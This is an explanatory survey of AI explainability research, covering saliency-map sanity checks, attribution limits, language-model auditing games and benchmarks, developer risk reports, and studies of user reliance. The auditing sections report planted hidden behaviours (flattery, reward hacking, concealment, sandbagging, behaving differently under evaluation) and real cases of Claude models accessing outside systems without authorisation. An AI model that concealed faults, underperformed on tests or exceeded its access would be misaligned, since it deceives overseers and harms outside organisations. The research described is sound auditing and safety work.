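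Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The heatmaps from the two failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using any model.

Grad-CAM, the method behind the heatmaps of doctors and nurses, therefore passed, while Guided Grad-CAM, which produced those of the sandbar and volcano, failed. Guided Grad-CAM had done slightly better than Grad-CAM on the masking test of faithfulness, so a method that does well on one check can still fail another.

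Whether a method passes also depends on how it is tested. On one of the 2018 similarity measures, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) moved on to specific bugs. They planted four kinds of fault and compared the resulting heatmaps with those of sound models or with the correct answer. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for a sound model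 were 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of heatmap.

| Planted fault | Heatmaps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Background predicts the class | Highlighted the background | Unsure (medians 2, 2 and 3) |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Hardly differed from those of a sound model | Rejected it because of its predictions |
| Weights reset to random values | Hardly changed, for Guided Backpropagation and similar methods | Rejected it because of its predictions |
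| Images unlike the training data | Often resembled those of a suitable model | Rejected it because of its predictions |

The background fault is the most important one here because it is a spurious cue. For the heatmap tests, the researchers put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal in them. Heatmaps from all the methods closely matched those for the background alone, with similarity between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 is identical. Against a stricter standard, a heatmap that marks only the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

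Yet this was also the fault the testers handled worst. Most noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. With the other faults, they could see wrong breeds on the screen, so they didn't need the heatmap. The researchers caution that people may rely on heatmaps more when they work with subjects they know less about than dogs.

In all of this work, the researchers knew which cues to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that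 class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when a faulty model relied on it and when a sound model ignored it. On the dog photographs, their similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. The methods did worse on blur, which they revealed poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

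They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty model, although people who saw heatmaps may have sensed a problem, since their median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one.

Among people who got the warning, only TCAV led to a clear rejection, with a median of 2. TCAV uses a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for one idea. The user supplies examples of an idea, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how strongly that idea affects the model's answer. It gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but someone has to think of hospital tags before TCAV can test for them.

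*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown and concluded, more optimistically, that some may work. Better methods may be possible, but this result doesn't remove the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues measured.

### Why an importance score can mislead

Heatmaps belong to a larger family called feature attribution, in which a method gives each part of the input a score for its importance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a popular group of these methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a model would respond to a change. The group includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the theorem covers any method with two properties:

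- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some set of comparison inputs.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

Both sound desirable. To see the trouble, take a model with a single feature, the strength of a watermark from 0 to 1. The image in question has strength 0.5, and half the comparison images have strength 0 and half have strength 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score: the output at 0.5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 1. Here are three invented models:

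| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small change near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output changes |
| Flat in the middle, falls to 0 at both ends | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The constant model's output doesn't depend on the watermark and the rising model's output depends only on the watermark, but both models get a score of 0. The third model gets a high score even though a small change in the watermark wouldn't change its output. The score combines a model's behavior near this image with its behavior far from it, and the user can't separate the two.

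Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can always happen if the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Suppose a user decides from the scores whether a model depends on a watermark. Sensitivity is the share of dependent models the user catches, and specificity is the share of independent models the user clears, each in the worst case. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the user can do no better than by flipping a coin.

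The worst case needn't be typical, so the researchers also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but they were also near chance on images. However, the image tests scored single pixels, while a developer looking at a heatmap judges whole regions. The researchers didn't test Grad-CAM, and the theorem doesn't cover it because its values don't have to add up in the required way.

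*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved a related result for much simpler models, where even one group of correlated features makes scores for individual features fail. To fix this, it proposes scoring groups of features together.

To test whether a model depends on a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the model's output. They calculated that about 20,000 queries would be enough to catch over 90% of cases in which a model with reasonably smooth outputs depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. That is a lot of queries for one small question, but a computer can run them unattended. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph applies the same method, but relies on a good hypothesis instead of brute force.

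### Where the methods stand in 2026

The most serious recent challenge comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which revisits the horse story. The researchers made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. One version had a faint watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, another had it on half of each, and the last had no watermarks.

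Networks trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark. Their score (the chance of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) was 92% on images like those they trained on, but fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the even version scored 89% on both sets of images.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including the one from the horse study, with the same settings. All five highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, even those trained on images without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. The methods mostly responded to sharp, conspicuous shapes, much as an edge detector does.

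The diagnosis of the horse classifier still holds, because the edited photographs confirmed it. But this result means the heatmap alone was poor evidence, since it might have highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, so their result can't be applied to the doctor and nurse example without further work.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Cluster Paths* (2025) added coloured patches to animal photographs and found that heatmaps agreed with two methods that examine the network's internal layers. One of these methods looked up the training images that the network represented most similarly to a test image. When the test image had a red patch, over 90% of those training images had one too, whatever the animal. This evidence doesn't depend on how eye-catching the patch is in a heatmap, so the objection from Clark and colleagues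 applies less to it than to the heatmaps.

A heatmap also can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that classified a sheep as a cow because of a red patch in its training data. The test photograph had no patch, so a Grad-CAM heatmap couldn't show the cause. Tracing the error to the most influential training images, and to the regions that mattered within them, revealed the patch.

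Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, aim to reduce the work of reading heatmaps one at a time. Their tables add up the importance of named parts, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas, over many images. This can reveal that a classifier relies on backgrounds or watermarks even when its accuracy on unusual images hardly changes. But the tables leave out any cue that hasn't been named, and any bias in the heatmaps carries over into the totals.

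Heatmaps are currently an easy way to generate hypotheses about which visible cues a model uses. They are weak evidence that a hypothesis is true, and even weaker evidence that the model doesn't use spurious cues.

### Signs that an explanation has misled its user

- Editing the cue makes no difference. If a classifier really relies on a tag, removing it should weaken the answer and adding it elsewhere should strengthen it. The edit can itself disturb the model, so the developer should also blank out an equally large area somewhere else for comparison.
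- The same heatmap appears for a model that can't be using the cue, such as one with random weights or one that never saw the cue in training.
- The story fits only the photographs that inspired it. Developers can guard against this by writing down, before they open a new batch, what would count against their hypothesis.
- Retraining without the cue doesn't help on balanced data. The model may have switched to another cue, or the suspected one may never have mattered.
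- The user would have reached the same verdict from the predictions alone, in which case the explanation may have added only confidence.
- The user approved the model because its heatmaps fell on the right object. A heatmap centred on a knee joint looks reassuring, but the model could still be responding to how blurred the X-ray is.

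## Auditing language models for faults that tests miss

Some faults in a language model never show up as wrong answers on a test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and behaves normally with everyone else. Such a model could outscore people on every exam, and a tester who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have no reason to suspect the fault. Making the model more capable doesn't remove the fault, because it is a habit rather than a lack of ability.

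A more capable model's failures can be more dangerous, because people give it more important work and watch it less closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) relays Anthropic's point that its model Mythos could be both its best aligned so far, meaning the closest to behaving as its developers intend, and the one whose failures are most dangerous.

Strong models can also undermine tests. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and behaved differently because of it. The company also warned that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test. A tester who sees only the outputs can't easily distinguish a model that behaves well in general from one that behaves well only during tests. The two presumably differ in their internal computation, which is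 the main reason to examine it.

### The auditing game

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, wanted tools that would catch such problems reliably. Evan Hubinger set out his understanding of Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which describes an exercise called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools but without looking at the network's errors.

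The ban on looking at errors makes this a test of the tools. In the study of dog-breed classifiers, by contrast, people could reject most of the faulty models from the predictions alone.

Olah hoped that success in the game would carry over to real problems. Developers could inspect a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Hubinger adds the condition that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

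Marks, Treutlein and colleagues adapted the game to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave the model a reward-hacking objective, which was to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, whether or not it did what its developers wanted. They did this partly by training it on documents written for the purpose, and they also trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it.

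The tools in that study included sparse autoencoders, which the next part explains, and two ways of getting a chat model to write outside its role as the assistant. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message or continue raw text with no chat format. A model that has learned to keep something out of its answers may still reveal it in this other writing.

Three teams out of four is a good result, but it concerns one model with one fault. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests, and auditors could not identify these models from inputs and outputs alone. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because the players can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the teams with AI agents, although they still used the model from the game by Marks and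 colleagues.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations.

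In the basic version, let *x* be the list of activations, *dₖ* the direction for feature *k* and *fₖ* the strength of that feature, which is never negative. The autoencoder learns the directions, and a rule for calculating the strengths, so that

*x* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + *f₃d₃* + …

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ × (*f₁* + *f₂* + *f₃* + …). The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, which is what "sparse" means here.

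In an invented example, the activations are a list of only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction the model uses for, say, flattery, the autoencoder has recovered a concept vector.

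Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do this. A sparse autoencoder is attractive for auditing because it produces a list of candidate concepts, whereas TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

It is hard to check whether the list is right, because nobody has the true list of a language model's concepts to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations. Still, an auditor shouldn't take the absence of a worrying feature as evidence that the model has no worrying concept.

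### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders helped people understand models, they should help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The team chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of the company's language models.

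The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, wording designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which used different jailbreaks and disguises.

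The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed.

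The autoencoders did help in one way, by quickly exposing spurious cues in the data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details such as ending in a bracket. The team removed these cues before the main comparison, which may have helped the probes, since a probe could have relied on them too. But this advantage may not be unique to autoencoders, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot spurious correlations and poor data about as well.

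Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They said their own experiment wouldn't have justified this alone, but that several other groups had reported failures on other tasks. The ambitious goal is to recover the true concepts inside a model, but they doubted that current autoencoders came close, or even that such a set of concepts exists. They argued pragmatically that partial understanding can still be worth having if it helps someone debug a strange failure or detect deception, and that researchers can check whether it does by comparing it with the best simple alternative.

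Arguably, this counts only partly against auditing with autoencoders, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects.

It suits a developer who knows which fault to look for and wants to monitor for it cheaply. An auditor usually doesn't know the fault in advance. Smith and colleagues themselves expected autoencoders to remain useful for exploring unexplained failures, citing the game by Marks and colleagues.

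### Reading internals or asking questions

*AuditBench* tests that use directly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the model, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour, which made 56 models in all. They then trained every version not to disclose its behaviour, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised disclosure explicitly.

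The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
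| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all on the suspect model without examining its internals, and gives the results to the agent. One of these tools exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When this model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read or modify internals helped with this behaviour.

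But the scores in the table partly reflect the value of the helper. Without one, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The internal tools had no comparable helper to explore on the agent's behalf, and several of them read activations only from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The results show that the best package available in early 2026 was question-only, but not that a model's outputs contain more evidence than its internals.

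Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the concealment training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Success on those averaged 22.2%, and no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

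Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 of 16 with each of two question-only tools.

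The agents often guessed badly even when a tool gave them good evidence, a shortfall that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, yet the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

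The scores also overstate how well the agent audits. It gets ten guesses, and a developer would still have to find out which one was right. And every model in the benchmark has a planted fault, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

All of these experiments use deliberately planted faults. Natural faults, which arise by accident over long and varied training, may be harder to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A tool that examines these representations may therefore be detecting traces of the planting that would be absent from a model whose fault developed more diffusely.

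Question-only audits can also look impressive because the target's builders made a model that readily voices its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases and compared its success with how often each model voiced its bias. The correlation was 0.79 when the agent could only ask questions.

The best argument for using planted faults is that researchers can count how many an audit missed, which they can't do with natural faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues try to reduce this problem by varying how they plant and conceal the behaviours. They also advise against trusting a tool that works on only one kind of target. If planted faults are easier to find, a tool's failures are more informative than its successes, because a tool that can't find planted faults has little chance with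 natural ones. The 22.2% result on the hardest models is discouraging whether or not planted faults are easier.

However, natural faults aren't always better hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Nobody had trained them to conceal what they did, and the evidence was in the transcripts.

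Finding the incidents was the hard part. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, identified three but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A search like this can work without any interpretability, but it can find only what a model has already done.

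The incidents also illustrate why an answer key is useful. Without one, people can read the same transcripts and still disagree about whether the model has a fault, let alone what it is. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

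### Internal inspection in safety assessments

Developers now use audits to support decisions about real models. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in which it found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing hidden objectives. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, this conclusion drew on alignment audits, interpretability research and simulated evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledged that rare misalignment, triggered only in particular contexts, remained possible. The model that favours Anthropic researchers has this type of fault.

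Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument into explicit claims. One is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the training of these models and its alignment assessment. None on its own supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

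Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion if they can fail separately. Suppose two checks each miss a faulty model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it only 4% of the time. If the model escapes both for the same reason, such as recognising that it is being tested, the figure could be as high as 20%. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Inspecting a model's internals would be most valuable if it failed for different reasons from behavioural tests.

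That independence is easy to lose. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Internal tools could lose their independence in the same way. Olah and his co-authors pointed out years earlier that a model trained to look good through an interpretability tool may end up fooling its developers.

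METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

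Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic, the model's limited capability, fits poorly with the 2016 scheme, which places the search for failures in the stage when systems are weak. That reason will cease to apply as models improve. A developer who wants to call the risk low will then need good evidence about the model's goals, but on the hardest planted faults the auditing agent was wrong more than three times out of four.

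## Testing whether explanations make users' trust appropriate

A developer who audits a model decides once whether to release it, but its users must decide whether to believe each answer. Selvaraju and colleagues hoped that explanations would help users of a human-level system trust it appropriately.

Users need appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes a bad answer sound good can cause overreliance, which means following advice that is wrong.

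Studies of "trust" measure at least four different things:

- Stated trust: how reliable people say the system is, usually on a rating scale.
- Preference: which of two explanations people like better.
- Reliance: how often people follow the system's advice.
- Joint accuracy: how often people's final decisions are right when they have the system's help.

An explanation can raise stated trust, win every preference vote and increase reliance without improving a single decision.

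### Ratings and votes

The Grad-CAM paper measured stated trust. Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a less accurate image classifier, using only photographs that both had labelled correctly. They showed 54 crowd workers the label and one visual explanation from each network, and asked which network seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 slightly more reliable and 0 equally reliable, while negative scores favoured AlexNet. VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM explanations and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation explanations.

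The workers picked out the better network without seeing either make a mistake, which is impressive. But they never had to decide whether to accept a particular label, and since every label was right, they could not over-rely. The score of 1.00 is also a reason for caution, because workers favoured VGG-16 even when they saw images from Guided Backpropagation, which failed the scrambled-weights test. They may have been responding to something superficial, such as how sharp the images looked.

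In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) measured which of two kinds of heatmap people preferred. They showed 13 people 250 photographs, each with one heatmap from Grad-CAM and one from their modified method, and asked which heatmap better described the object. They divided one point per photograph in proportion to the votes. The modified method got 109.69 points, Grad-CAM got 56.08, and 84.23 went to "same".

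The researchers concluded that their heatmaps inspire greater trust in the model. But both sets of heatmaps explained the same network giving the same answers, so the network deserved the same trust in both cases. If people trust it more because a heatmap covers the whole dog, they haven't learned anything about when the network fails.

People's stated reliance on a system also predicts their behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who drew more on the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

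### Two rates of reliance

Counting how often people follow advice isn't enough either, because the count mixes good advice with bad. Researchers therefore calculate two rates, and both require the person's own answer from before they saw the advice:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
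- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Someone who always obeys the system scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high.

Take the invented 100 cases from the section on measurement. The person and the system are both right on 70. The system offers 15 useful corrections, and in another 10 cases it contradicts a person who is right. Suppose that persuasive explanations change people's behaviour like this:

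| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections accepted | 10 of 15 (67%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Wrong corrections resisted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Final score | 70 + 10 + 6 = 86 | 70 + 14 + 1 = 85 |

With explanations, people side with the system in 23 of the 25 disagreements, up from 14. A study that measured only reliance would show a large increase in trust. But the accuracy of person and system together has fallen, and they have lost their one-point advantage over the system alone.

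The same change in behaviour has very different effects if the system is weaker or stronger. Applying these rates to the other two invented systems from the measurement section, with the same person, gives these scores:

| | Weaker system | Roughly level system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 50 | 85 | 96 |
| Person, without explanations | 69.3 | 86 | 91.2 |
| Person, with persuasive explanations | 53.2 | 85 | 95.0 |

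Real people would presumably resist the weaker system more often, since they would soon notice its mistakes. With the stronger system, explanations that merely persuade raise the score by almost four points, even though people become much worse at catching its errors. An experimenter who tests explanations on a system far better than its users can therefore get an impressive result even if the explanations only persuade. The users would score higher still if they copied the system every time.

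In several experiments, real people have moved in this direction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, accepted more good advice but also more bad advice, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

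In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference.

Making explanations more persuasive doesn't always increase reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations with a prediction with no explanation. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, and the extreme ones may have put people off. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

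A test that can separate persuasion from discernment needs these steps:

1. Measure how well people do alone and how well the system does alone.
2. Randomly assign people to see the advice with or without the explanation. Both groups should see the system's confidence, which is cheap to display and may be all that users need.
3. Record each person's answer before showing the advice.
4. Include enough cases in which the system is wrong and people tend to be right. At the rates in the invented example, a study with 20 ordinary cases would contain only two.
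5. Report both reliance rates and the final accuracy.

Recording people's answers first has a drawback, because it can change how they behave.

### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up amounts for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the prediction. Some versions of the model used two features and others used eight, but their predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so the experiments compared ways of presenting the model.

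In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also expressed slightly more confidence in their model (0.25 higher on a five-point scale) than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they didn't follow it any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than its users on typical apartments.

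The last apartment was included to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though the figure might have helped them notice the error.

Participants showed the same pattern of behaviour in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels. The harm to error detection was significant, but the difference in stated confidence no longer was.

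In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they met the model. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the transparent two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one. This time, people who saw inside the model were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. Making an estimate first may have led them to look at the apartment carefully.

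Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that an apartment was unusual. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw inside the model again did worse than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

The participants were laypeople using one very simple model, and experts might cope better with the extra information. The researchers designed the test case by reading the model's numbers and working out what kind of apartment it would misprice. Transparency helped them find this fault, but it made the fault harder for participants to notice while they were pricing apartments.

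### When the system is no better than its users

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the systems in those studies were generally much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone scored 87.0%. The person and system together did not beat the system alone in any of the eight results they tabulated.

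They therefore selected cases on which the system was about as accurate as people, the situation in which the 2016 scheme calls for trust. The tasks were to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, to do the same for book reviews, and to answer multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. The system scored 84% on each set of reviews and 65% on the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the system.

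All participants who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. The results for beer reviews were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| System alone | 84% |
| Person with the system's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, plus highlighted words for the system's answer | 88% |

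People and the system together did better than either alone on all three tasks, so complementary performance is possible when the two are about equally good. But on each task, explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the system's confidence. Highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand did no better than the system's own, so poor explanations weren't the whole problem.

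These averages combine effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations helped people on the cases the system got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be wary.

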